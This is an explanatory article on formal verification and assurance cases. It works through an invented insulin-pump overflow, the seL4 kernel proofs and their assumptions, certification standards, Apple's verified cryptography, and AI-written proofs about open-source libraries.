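# Formal verification and assurance cases for secure and safety-critical systems

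## What formal verification and assurance cases are

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a computer system meets a precisely written requirement. A program checks the reasoning, and the result covers every situation that the mathematical description of the system allows, including those nobody thought to test. An assurance case is a wider argument, written for people to review, that a real system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. Its evidence can include a formal proof. Engineers use these methods where a software mistake could kill someone or give an attacker control, as in aircraft, medical devices, operating systems and encryption code.

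Proofs about programs are nearly as old as programs. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, dates the first to Alan Turing in 1949. Early proofs were written on paper and concerned very small programs. Tools to help write them appeared in the 1970s, but wide practical use came only decades later.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause other serious harm. A system that does exactly what its requirements say can also cause such harm if the requirements are wrong. A system is secure if it protects its data and functions against attackers. Safety engineering has traditionally assumed that failures are random and independent, as *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) points out, whereas security engineers face an informed adversary who can deliberately trigger even a rare fault. *High Assurance Cyber Military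 Systems*, the web page of a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, defines "high assurance" as being functionally correct and having appropriate safety and security properties. Code is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires for every permitted input. People must still decide which safety and security properties are appropriate.

### An invented insulin pump

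The following device and its fault are invented. A connected insulin pump receives dose requests by radio and must deliver no more than 10 units an hour. It keeps a number, `total`, for the units delivered so far, and resets it to zero when a new hour begins. When a request for `d` units arrives, the pump runs this code, in which `:=` means "becomes":

```
if total + d ≤ 10:
    deliver d
    total := total + d
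```

The code is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but the pump's processor stores each number in eight bits, enough for 0 to 255, and a sum above 255 wraps around to start again from 0. Suppose `total` is 9 and a request arrives for 250 units. The true sum is 259, but the processor computes 259 − 256 = 3. Because 3 is less than 10, the check passes, and the pump delivers 250 units and records a total of 3. The wearer has now received 259 units within the hour, and the pump would still deliver 7 more.

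Testing might not have caught this fault. With `total` between 0 and 10 and `d` between 0 and 255, there are 2,816 combinations, of which 55 wrongly pass the check. All 55 involve requests of 246 units or more, which a tester with realistic doses in mind may never enter. None occurs while `total` is zero, so a tester who restarts the pump before each trial will miss the fault whatever doses he tries. Testing nearby values may not reveal it either, since at a total of 9 the pump refuses 246 units but delivers 247. Such abrupt changes are common in software, and Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Assurance Cases*, concludes that nobody is justified in extrapolating from the cases they have examined to the ones they have not. A random fault would seldom hit one of the 55 combinations, but an attacker with a radio needs to know only one. Fisher and colleagues recall a researcher who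 in 2011 wirelessly made his own insulin pump deliver wrong doses.

A tester could try all 2,816 combinations and so establish whether this piece of code is correct. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this exception to the remark in its title, which comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). Exhaustive testing is seldom practical, however. Dijkstra's example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, which had 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

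### Specification, model and proof

Formal verification uses symbolic reasoning, as in algebra, to cover every case instead of testing samples. Rushby illustrates this with the difference of two squares. Calculating that (5 − 3) × (5 + 3) equals 5² − 3² confirms one case, while multiplying out (x − y) × (x + y) confirms every case. Similarly, the short formula x < y represents infinitely many pairs of numbers.

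To reason about a program like this, engineers need a specification and a model. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must do or must never do. The model describes mathematically how the system behaves, including what "+" means on its processor. A proof is a chain of steps, each permitted by a rule of logic, showing that the model meets the specification. The guarantee is unconditional only "within the assumptions of the formal model", according to *Formal verification*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

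For a single piece of code the specification usually takes the form of a contract:

{precondition} code {postcondition}

If the precondition holds when the code starts, and the code finishes, then the postcondition holds at the end. The notation goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which put the braces around the code instead of the conditions. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops, so engineers have to prove termination separately. Without that proof, a pump that freezes halfway through its code can still satisfy a contract of this kind.

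Suppose that the pump's makers choose the specification "the stored total never exceeds 10". Their contract is:

{total ≤ 10} code {total ≤ 10}

The proof is short. By Hoare's rule for assignments, for a condition to hold for `total` after `total := total + d`, it must hold for `total + d` beforehand. So the makers need to know that `total + d`, as the processor computes it, is at most 10, which the `if` has just tested. When the test fails, `total` keeps its old value, which was already at most 10. Since `total` starts at zero and no run of the code can break the condition, `total` is always at most 10.

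The proof is correct and accounts for the wrapping. Its conclusion still holds after the overdose, when the stored total is 3.

What the makers cared about was insulin in the wearer's body, and their specification concerned a number in the pump's memory. A better one needs a second quantity, `delivered`, for the insulin that the code has released this hour. This is an ordinary whole number that never wraps, and it exists only in the proof:

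{delivered = total and total ≤ 10} code {delivered = total and delivered ≤ 10}

The original code fails this contract, because the request for 250 units leaves `delivered` at 259 and `total` at 3. The repair is to change the check:

```
if d ≤ 10 − total:
```

As long as `total` lies between 0 and 10, `10 − total` does too, so the subtraction cannot wrap. A request that passes the new check makes the true sum at most 10, so the addition cannot wrap either, and the contract holds. When `total` is 9, only 1 more unit is allowed, so the pump rejects a request for 250.

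The repaired check depends on its precondition. If `total` were ever 11, `10 − total` would wrap to 255 and the pump would grant any request. The proof rules out the code itself causing this, but it does not cover a hardware glitch or an intruder who overwrites the memory.

Even the better specification leaves gaps. A pump that refuses every request satisfies it, so the makers should add a requirement that the pump deliver any requested dose that fits under the limit. They should also ask a doctor what "an hour" means. Because `total` returns to zero when a new hour begins, the pump can deliver 10 units at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01, so the specification is still wrong if the doctor meant any sixty minutes.

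### Three questions to ask of a proof

The pump separates three questions that the word "verified" tends to run together:

- Does the code meet the specification?
- Does the specification express what people meant?
- Does the model match the device?

A "yes" to one of them does not imply a "yes" to the others. The first two rows of this table show two ways the same overdose can occur despite a correct proof.

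| Check in the code | Specification | Addition in the model | Attempt at a proof | On the real, wrapping processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total + d ≤ 10 | stored total never exceeds 10 | wraps at 256 | succeeds | overdose possible: wrong specification |
| total + d ≤ 10 | delivered amount never exceeds 10 | never wraps | succeeds | overdose possible: wrong model |
| total + d ≤ 10 | delivered amount never exceeds 10 | wraps at 256 | fails | the failed proof exposes the fault |
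| d ≤ 10 − total | delivered amount never exceeds 10 | wraps at 256 | succeeds | the code keeps to the limit |

Hoare had already seen this difficulty with models and used overflow as his example. He described three kinds of machine. When a sum is too large, one wraps around to a small number, one stops, and one gives the largest number it can hold. The pump's original code gives an overdose only on the machine that wraps. If the processor stopped, the request for 250 units would never complete, and if it stayed at 255, the check would refuse the dose. Hoare concluded that a proof holds only on a machine that satisfies the axiom chosen by the proof's author.

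Logic can settle whether the code meets the specification. Other questions have to be checked against the world, for example by asking the doctor, reading the processor's manual, and measuring what comes out of the needle. Rushby calls the first kind of uncertainty logic doubt and the second epistemic doubt, which is doubt about the accuracy and completeness of what we know about the world. He argues that formal verification can eliminate logic doubt, so effort should go into addressing epistemic doubt.

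### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

Few people write such proofs by hand. The most automatic tools are solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas about things such as integers and arrays. To check the pump, an engineer asks for a `total` of at most 10 and a `d` such that the wrapped sum is at most 10 and the true sum is greater. With eight bits for each number, the problem has sixteen true-or-false variables. For the original check, the solver can return a `total` of 9 and a `d` of 250. For the repaired check, the corresponding problem has no solution, which is the proof. In the worst case such problems are intractable, but solvers have become very good at those that arise in practice. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran ten years of competition winners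 on the same computer. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best of 2011 needed about 40 seconds.

A model checker steps through the states that a model can reach and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample. For the pump, it would start from a total of zero, follow every possible request, and return a sequence such as "9 units, then 250 units". The counterexample has to be a sequence because no single request to a freshly started pump does any harm. Fisher and colleagues report that engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted model checking for their distributed systems because intuition is unreliable for one-in-a-million events, which happen every second at Amazon's scale.

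When a system has too many states or the argument is too intricate for automatic search, engineers use a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an AI writes the proof, and the program checks every step. Ringer and colleagues restrict the term "proof assistant" to tools whose finished proofs can be checked by a small program called the kernel. As long as the kernel is sound, mistakes by the proof's author or bugs elsewhere in the tool cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

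The strongest guarantees have tended to take the most work. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq, originally comprised about 35,000 lines, of which only 13% were the compiler's working code and the rest were specifications and proofs. Facebook's tool Infer required much less work and could check a programmer's change in under ten minutes, but it established only that the code would not follow a reference that points nowhere and would release resources such as memory.

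### Refinement and the trusted computing base

Proofs about large systems usually come in layers. The top layer is an abstract description, which for the pump might read "grant or refuse each request, and never let the hour's deliveries pass 10". A refinement proof shows that the abstract version allows everything a more detailed version can do. The repaired code refines this description, but the original code does not, because it can deliver 259 units, which the description forbids.

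A compiler translates programmers' code into the machine instructions that a processor runs, and a faulty compiler can produce instructions that violate a property that was proved for the code. If a proof covers only the programmers' code, the compiler belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Proving the property for the machine instructions removes the compiler from that base, as the seL4 team did for its operating-system kernel. The pump's processor, clock and motor would remain in it, as would the kernel of the proof assistant.

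In 1969, Hoare expected that once a program, its compiler and the hardware had all been proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He said this depended on a rigorous description of what the user intends, which is where the makers of the hypothetical pump went wrong.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case covers the questions that a proof leaves open. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Large cases break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something that people have measured, analysed or proved. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), non-binding guidance from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, recommends a safety assurance case for infusion pumps, including insulin pumps. For the invented pump, the main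 claim might be that it does not overdose its wearer in ordinary use. The proof of the repaired check would support the branch of the argument about the software's hourly limit. The FDA also lists causes of trouble such as a pump placed so far above the infusion site that the drug flows by itself, a mechanism out of calibration, a key pressed twice and a security breach. Proving the dose check correct does not address these causes, which call for bench measurements, trials with users and a security analysis.

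A proof also cannot establish its own relevance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on assurance cases, distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from a sound one, which is valid and also has true premises. Suppose the makers had used their first proof to argue that the insulin delivered never exceeds 10, because the stored total never exceeds 10 and the stored total equals the insulin delivered. This argument is valid but not sound, because the proof establishes the first premise but the second is false.

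In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) treats a formal verification as a single item of evidence, comparable to an airflow calculation for a wing. Its internal steps are of little interest to a reviewer of the case. The reviewer needs reasons to believe that the formal statement means the same as the plain-language claim, that the model represents the real artefact, and that the verification tools are trustworthy. Engineers set out such arguments in prose, diagrams or formal logic, but in every notation people have to judge whether the premises are true.

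They also have to reassess the case when the system changes, and the standard calls for maintaining it throughout the system's life. If the pump had started with a processor that sticks at 255, its original code would have kept to the limit, and a case based on that fact would have been sound. Switching later to a cheaper processor that wraps would make the pump dangerous, even if the code stayed the same.

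## The seL4 operating-system kernel

The proof of the pump's dose check assumed that no other software could overwrite `total`. The operating system's kernel is responsible for keeping programs out of each other's memory, so a bug in the kernel can undermine a proof about any program that runs on it. In 2009, seL4 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its source code meets its specification. A research group in Australia, now part of UNSW Sydney, wrote the proof in Isabelle and completed it on 29 July 2009.

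### Why the kernel is small

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can access all memory and devices. In Linux it includes file systems, networking and device drivers, and a mistake in any of them can crash the whole machine. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, concludes in *seL4* that mainstream systems contain thousands of faults, by applying a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines to their tens of millions of lines of code.

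A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory. seL4 has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code. It runs threads, sets up separate memory areas, passes calls and signals between programs, and forwards interrupts from devices. Its small size made a complete proof feasible, but small size alone does not make a kernel safe. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on microkernels, such as QNX and INTEGRITY.

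seL4 decides who may do what by means of capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that names one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and the rights its holder has over it. A program without a capability for an object cannot touch it. Holders can pass on copies with the same or fewer rights and can later revoke them. On the invented insulin pump, the radio software could hold a capability to send requests to the dose checker, and none for the motor or for the memory that contains `total`. An attacker who took over the radio software could still ask for doses, but could neither drive the motor nor change the record.

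### From the specification to the C code

The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does, but not how. For example, it says that revoking a capability removes everything derived from it. To do this, the C code has to find the right records in memory, repair the links between them and update the tables that the processor uses to look up addresses. A design-level description between the two includes the data structures but not the C code.

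To prove refinement, the team defined when a state of the detailed version corresponds to a state of the abstract one. For each kernel operation, they then showed that if the two states correspond beforehand, the abstract version permits a step after which they correspond again. Since every operation preserves the correspondence, so does any sequence of operations. The dose check needed only one invariant, `total ≤ 10`, but the kernel proof needs many such facts that hold between operations, for example that every stored link leads to a valid record.

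The result, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, is that the C code behaves "precisely as specified in the seL4 specification and nothing more". This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of an array or following an invalid pointer, because the specification contains no such steps.

### Security properties

Since the specification could itself be wrong, the team went on to prove three properties of it:

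- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information without authorisation.

The proof of availability depends heavily on seL4's design. Many kernels allocate memory from their own pool as programs make requests, so a hostile program can try to exhaust it. seL4 has no such pool after start-up because it gives all free memory to the first user-level program. Any program that later requests a new kernel object must supply the memory for it.

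Refinement extends these results to the C code, because any property that holds for every behaviour the specification allows also holds for every behaviour of the code. For confidentiality, the specification must also leave open no choice that the code could make according to another program's secret. If it let the kernel return either of two answers, for example, code that used the secret to choose between them would still refine it.

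The theorems also depend on how the system is built. Integrity fails if the builder gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. Confidentiality holds only between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. If one group's workload could change when the others run, the others could learn something from the change. Until 2026 the proof required a single timetable, fixed when the kernel was compiled. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a proved version that can change timetables while running, for example after start-up.

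### Checking the compiled kernel

So far the guarantee depends on the GCC compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The definition of C is also ambiguous enough that a compiler may give a statement a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof.

The seL4 team uses translation validation, checking the machine code that GCC produced for this one program rather than proving the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did. A tool derives the machine code's behaviour from a formal description of the processor's instructions, translates both this and the C code into a common form, and uses solvers to show, function by function, that the machine code does only what the C code allows. GCC can have bugs as long as none of them affected this kernel. The team has to rerun the check whenever the code or the compiler changes.

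With this machine-code proof, the guarantee runs from the security properties to the instructions that the processor executes. This proof is slightly weaker than the others because it relies on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges do not provide the same assurance as Isabelle. *The seL4 verification project*, a page from UNSW's Trustworthy Systems group, lists the machine-code proof for only the 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V designs.

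### What the proof cost

The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*, and the developers check every change to the verified code against them before accepting it. Heiser maintains that the effort was no higher than for traditionally engineered high-assurance software, which comes without a proof, but he thinks only a component with so many uses can justify that effort.

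Size matters so much because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If verifying a 1,000-line specification takes one person-year, a 4,000-line specification takes 4² = 16 person-years. If engineers could split the larger specification into four independent 1,000-line modules, the total would be 4 person-years. In general, splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* equal modules reduces the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

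Real projects save less because each interaction between modules must also be specified. If the four modules came to 1,500 lines each, the effort would be 4 × 1.5² = 9 person-years. At 2,000 lines each, it would be 16 person-years, the same as without the split. seL4 is also hard to split because its functions depend heavily on one another. Its designers had already moved everything that could stand alone out of the kernel, so little remained to separate.

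The same law explains why nobody has done this for Linux. Heiser estimates that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times longer, the effort would be a million times greater, or 11 million person-years.

### What the proofs assume

The trusted computing base still includes parts of the kernel and all the hardware. The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the proofs' assumptions, each of which could allow a different kind of failure if it is false.

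| Assumption | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | One program's data stays in a processor register when the next program runs |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a consistent starting state | The kernel starts with, say, some of its own memory in another program's hands |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A flipped bit changes a capability |
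| The kernel manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly | A program reads outdated data or keeps access to memory that it should have lost |
| The team identified every condition for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | The kernel reads or writes the wrong place |
| Devices that write to memory directly are absent or well behaved | A network card overwrites the kernel |
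| The hardware model includes every channel that can carry information (confidentiality only) | A program infers a secret from timing |

Attackers can deliberately cause some of these failures. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A compromised driver could instruct a network card to write over the kernel, so the Foundation says that drivers for such devices need their own proofs. Some processors have a unit that system builders can use to restrict which memory a device can reach.

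Two of the assumptions turned out to be false in verified versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical fault on 32-bit Arm processors. When a program requested cache maintenance on a page of memory, the kernel did not check that the page was still in use, and if it was not, the whole system crashed. The proof had assumed that cache operations could not affect the kernel's behaviour. Every earlier release had the fault, but components in systems built with the two standard seL4 frameworks lack the capabilities needed to trigger it. The second fault, of medium severity, let a precisely timed action in one thread overwrite another thread's register value, because the thread-switching code did not save that register.

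The Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This comparison is more informative than a bug count for seL4 alone because the same project wrote both kinds of code. This is also why the developers still run hundreds of tests for each change. Tests can check the proofs' assumptions, the unverified versions and whether the specification matches what users expect.

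### What remained unproved in 2026

Heiser's article of March 2026 named four gaps, and by the end of the year one had closed and another had partly closed.

Proofcraft announced a proof of seL4's confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors on 21 August, though the proof had been due by the middle of the year. Proofcraft had already proved functional correctness and integrity. The confidentiality proof applies to the kernel's C code, and the UNSW group's list of processors with a binary check does not include 64-bit Arm.

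The real-time version was due in 2027. It serves devices on which safety-critical and less important software share a processor. Giving the critical task top priority is not always enough. In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds out of every 100, but the device could lose network packets if the loop ran without interruption. The real-time kernel can let a network driver interrupt the loop for at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the loop at least 80% of the processor. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2026, and the work uncovered faults that the developers fixed. The Arm proof is still in progress. Functional correctness does not guarantee that tasks meet their deadlines, which also depends on how long each kernel operation can take. The UNSW group has analysed those times for some RISC-V processors.

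A proof for multicore use is further off. The existing proofs cover a kernel on a single core, where one operation finishes before another can interfere. With several cores, two operations could change the same data at once, and a proof would have to cover every order in which their steps might mix. Methods for such proofs exist, but Lewis (2024) told seL4 developers that they work for small, self-contained algorithms, whereas seL4 is neither small in that sense nor modular. The project's approach is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so that the copies share as little as possible. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of this design for the third quarter of 2028. The design may also be faster. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reports that the current multicore version, in which all cores share one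 kernel and one lock, can add around 50% overhead to critical operations.

The last gap is timing channels. Suppose two programs share a processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the first program uses certain addresses, its data pushes some of the second program's data out of the cache. The second program can time its own memory accesses, see which have become slow, and work out what the first was doing, possibly learning a secret key. The kernel has passed no message between them, and the confidentiality proof does not cover the leak. Researchers at UNSW have built defences called time protection into seL4 and are trying to prove that they work. Rob Sison, who works on the proof, reported in September that a new approach had removed the main cause of conflicts with the existing correctness proofs, but the work is unfinished.

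Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not mean having a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some combinations of processor and features. Release 16.0.0 also fixed a fault in an unverified version for Intel-type processors. The fault let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it, acting together, run code of their choice inside the kernel.

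### Proofs with help from AI

AI systems can now do a large part of this kind of work. He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with Isabelle's automatic tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. This figure overstates how much of the original project AI could have done, because people had already decided which theorems would together show that the kernel was correct and had stated each one. Finding the right invariants was much of the difficulty.

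Longer projects suggest that AI can do some of this planning too. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle proof in three weeks, with little guidance beyond encouragement to continue. This is half the length of the first seL4 proof, though the theorem was in financial mathematics and line counts measure difficulty only roughly. For software, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents AI-written proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. Proofcraft did not mention AI when it announced its two main seL4 proofs of 2026.

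Specification size would still matter if proofs became cheaper. If the cost of AI-written proofs also grew with the square of the specification's length, a hundredfold fall in cost would allow a specification only ten times as long for the same money.

For release 17.0.0 in 2026, seL4's developers audited unverified versions of the kernel and the unproved parts of verified versions. They thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the security problems they fixed.

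### Where seL4 runs and why it is hard to use

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024. The company MEP built it into a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground. Heiser also lists national-security systems and autonomous aircraft, including a drone that hackers failed to compromise at a 2021 conference. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps fund the proofs, has worked on seL4 projects for ten years.

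Adoption has still been slow, largely because of the minimal design that made the proof possible. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says designing a fast and flexible system on it takes rare expertise. Most successful products came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates.

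Ready-made operating systems built on seL4 now do some of this work. The UNSW group's LionsOS, for example, splits its services into small programs with fixed connections, so builders don't have to handle capabilities themselves. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Most components in a sample point-of-sale system have fewer than 500 lines. Because seL4 isolates the components, engineers can verify each one separately and come closer to the ideal saving from the square law than they could inside the kernel. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

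Builders can also run Linux, with its existing drivers, in a virtual machine on seL4. The proofs then help to contain the damage if Linux fails, but they don't make Linux itself more reliable.

### Common Criteria and other certification

A company that sells a secure product often needs a certificate as well as a proof. Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its evaluation assurance levels run from EAL 1 to EAL 7 and indicate how thoroughly evaluators must examine a product.

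Formal methods become compulsory only at EAL 6. At EAL 7, developers must write a formal security policy, a formal functional specification and a formal design, and prove that these correspond. They can show informally that the code corresponds to the design. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* explains that seL4's proofs extend to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary. The proofs therefore exceed what EAL 7 requires in this respect.

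That does not give seL4, or a product containing it, an EAL 7 certificate. The requirements for formal proof fall under product development, one of six classes of evidence in Common Criteria. The others include testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life. Evaluators also assess a specific product against specific security objectives, and a firewall built on seL4 can still have badly chosen rules. In an assurance case, the proof would support the claim that the kernel isolates programs, but other evidence would have to show that the builder separated the right programs.

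Safety standards leave a similar gap between what a proof provides and what an assessor wants. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recommends "formal verification" at its two highest risk levels, but accepts tests against a formal specification. DO-178C, for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at its strictest level. It also requires evidence that verification tools are reliable, and the Foundation knows of no project that has done this for Isabelle.

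Sometimes a proof has counted for less than weaker evidence. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, found that a draft European standard for operating systems, written to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, did not mention formal verification. Under that draft, the maker of a formally verified kernel would still have had to scan its code for memory errors that the proof already excluded, or rewrite it in a language that prevents them. By September 2026 the drafters had accepted three additions she proposed, on functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard was not yet final.

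## Encryption code and open-source libraries, proved by experts and by AI

The seL4 team designed a kernel small enough to verify, but the programmers of most software that people rely on wrote it to be fast or useful and seldom thought about proof. Three projects in 2026 proved theorems about production code. Apple's engineers verified new encryption routines in May. In October, Anthropic and a company called Theorem had an AI model write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of a program built on the code of the Signal messenger.

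### Apple's corecrypto

Apple's corecrypto library handles encryption, hashing, random numbers and digital signatures on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple has added two algorithms meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers: ML-KEM, which two devices use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which a device uses to sign data. NIST, the US standards agency, published them as FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. Apple's engineers had to show that their code computes what these standards prescribe, whereas the makers of the invented pump first had to decide what their code should compute.

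Apple's corecrypto library was difficult to verify because Apple had rewritten the public reference code to make it faster and safer. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes mathematical shortcuts in the portable C code and hand-written routines in ARM64 assembly, the instruction language of Apple's processors. Such routines contain too many carries and borrows, too deep in the computation, for tests to cover thoroughly.

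Such code can fail when a sum grows too large for the space that stores it. ML-KEM works with remainders after division by 3,329, so each number lies between 0 and 3,328. Finding a remainder is slow, so fast code waits until it has added several numbers. Apple's C code stores the numbers in sixteen bits, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Nine of them add up to at most 29,952, which fits, but ten can reach 33,280, which wraps around to −32,256. The code would then compute a remainder of 1,034 instead of 3,319.

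Checking each routine separately would not reveal this fault. Apple's published specification for adding two lists of numbers uses machine words that wrap around, as the C code's numbers do, so the addition routine meets its specification even when the sum is useless to the next routine. The engineers also had to prove that each routine's output values stay within the range the next routine can handle. In terms of contracts, each routine's postcondition has to imply the next routine's precondition.

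No single tool could connect the C code to the standard. The tool SAW is good at reasoning about C but lacks the advanced mathematics in the standards, which Isabelle can express. Apple therefore built a chain:

| From | To | How Apple connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Portable C code | Cryptol, a language for describing algorithms | Engineers translate by hand, and SAW proves that the result matches the C |
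| Cryptol model | Isabelle | A program by the company Galois translates automatically |
| Published standard | Isabelle | Engineers translate by hand |
| Isabelle model of the C code | Isabelle version of the standard | A proof of more than 50,000 steps, which Isabelle checks |
| ARM64 routine | The C routine it replaces | A further proof in Isabelle |

The two manual translations carry different risks. If an engineer makes a mistake translating C into Cryptol, SAW will find that the two disagree. No tool can compare the Isabelle version of the standard with the published document, so people have to read both. The automatic translator is also part of the trusted computing base, since a mistake in it could lead the engineers to prove something about the wrong model.

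Apple's engineers proved that each ARM64 routine does the same thing as a C routine they had already verified. They didn't compare the ARM64 routines directly with the standard because processor instructions look nothing like the mathematics. They can later replace one routine without redoing the whole proof.

The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases, values could leave the expected range and produce wrong output, and Apple says the existing tests might never have caught this. The engineers fixed the error before the code reached a product. They also found an error in someone else's proof and repaired it for the parameters that corecrypto uses.

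Apple still assumes that the compiler translates the verified C code correctly, an assumption that the seL4 team removed by checking the compiled kernel. SAW also could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple verified the core routine that processes a message one block at a time and relied on tests for the rest. The proofs cover only functional correctness and do not show that the code takes the same time whatever the secret key is. Apple used simulation and other tests to look for such timing leaks.

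### From fuzz tests to theorems

Few libraries have a published standard as detailed as ML-KEM's, but many have fuzz tests. In a fuzz test, a short program called a harness takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A tool called a fuzzer runs the harness on a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests continuously on open-source software.

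A harness already contains a modest specification. Whatever bytes arrive, the library should not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion, which is a check that a programmer has written into the code. A fuzzer can only sample the inputs, since there are more than 10<sup>240</sup> strings of just 100 bytes. Anthropic and Theorem kept the harnesses but replaced the sample with a statement about all inputs up to a size limit:

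For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.

They compiled each harness, together with its library, for RISC-V, a processor design with relatively simple instructions. The theorem is about the resulting machine code, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a harness calls into a library. The theorems do not apply to library functions that no harness reaches, and a library can have many of these.

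The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, about 140 times as long as all the seL4 proofs combined. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

A proof attempt on faulty code fails, as it did for the pump's original dose check, and the point of failure can lead to the bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory, which attackers can often exploit. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem holds for the repaired code, so users benefit only if they install the fix. Anthropic published the proofs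 for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct.

The machine model is narrower than most real settings. It describes a program with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its library code in a single file. Two threads changing the same data at once could still cause a crash, and so could faulty hardware.

Most people also run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic acknowledges. A laptop with an Intel-type (x86) processor runs different machine code, usually with a different version of the standard C library. The theorem is good evidence about the source code, but the laptop's owner again has to trust the compiler.

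Proving the same for x86 is harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares RISC-V and x86 versions of a routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version that an x86 processor selected has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and even a trivial program runs it while starting up. Zellic, a security company, started its x86 verification project in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had published a proof about one small x86 program's run from launch to exit. The proof assumes one particular processor model and allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

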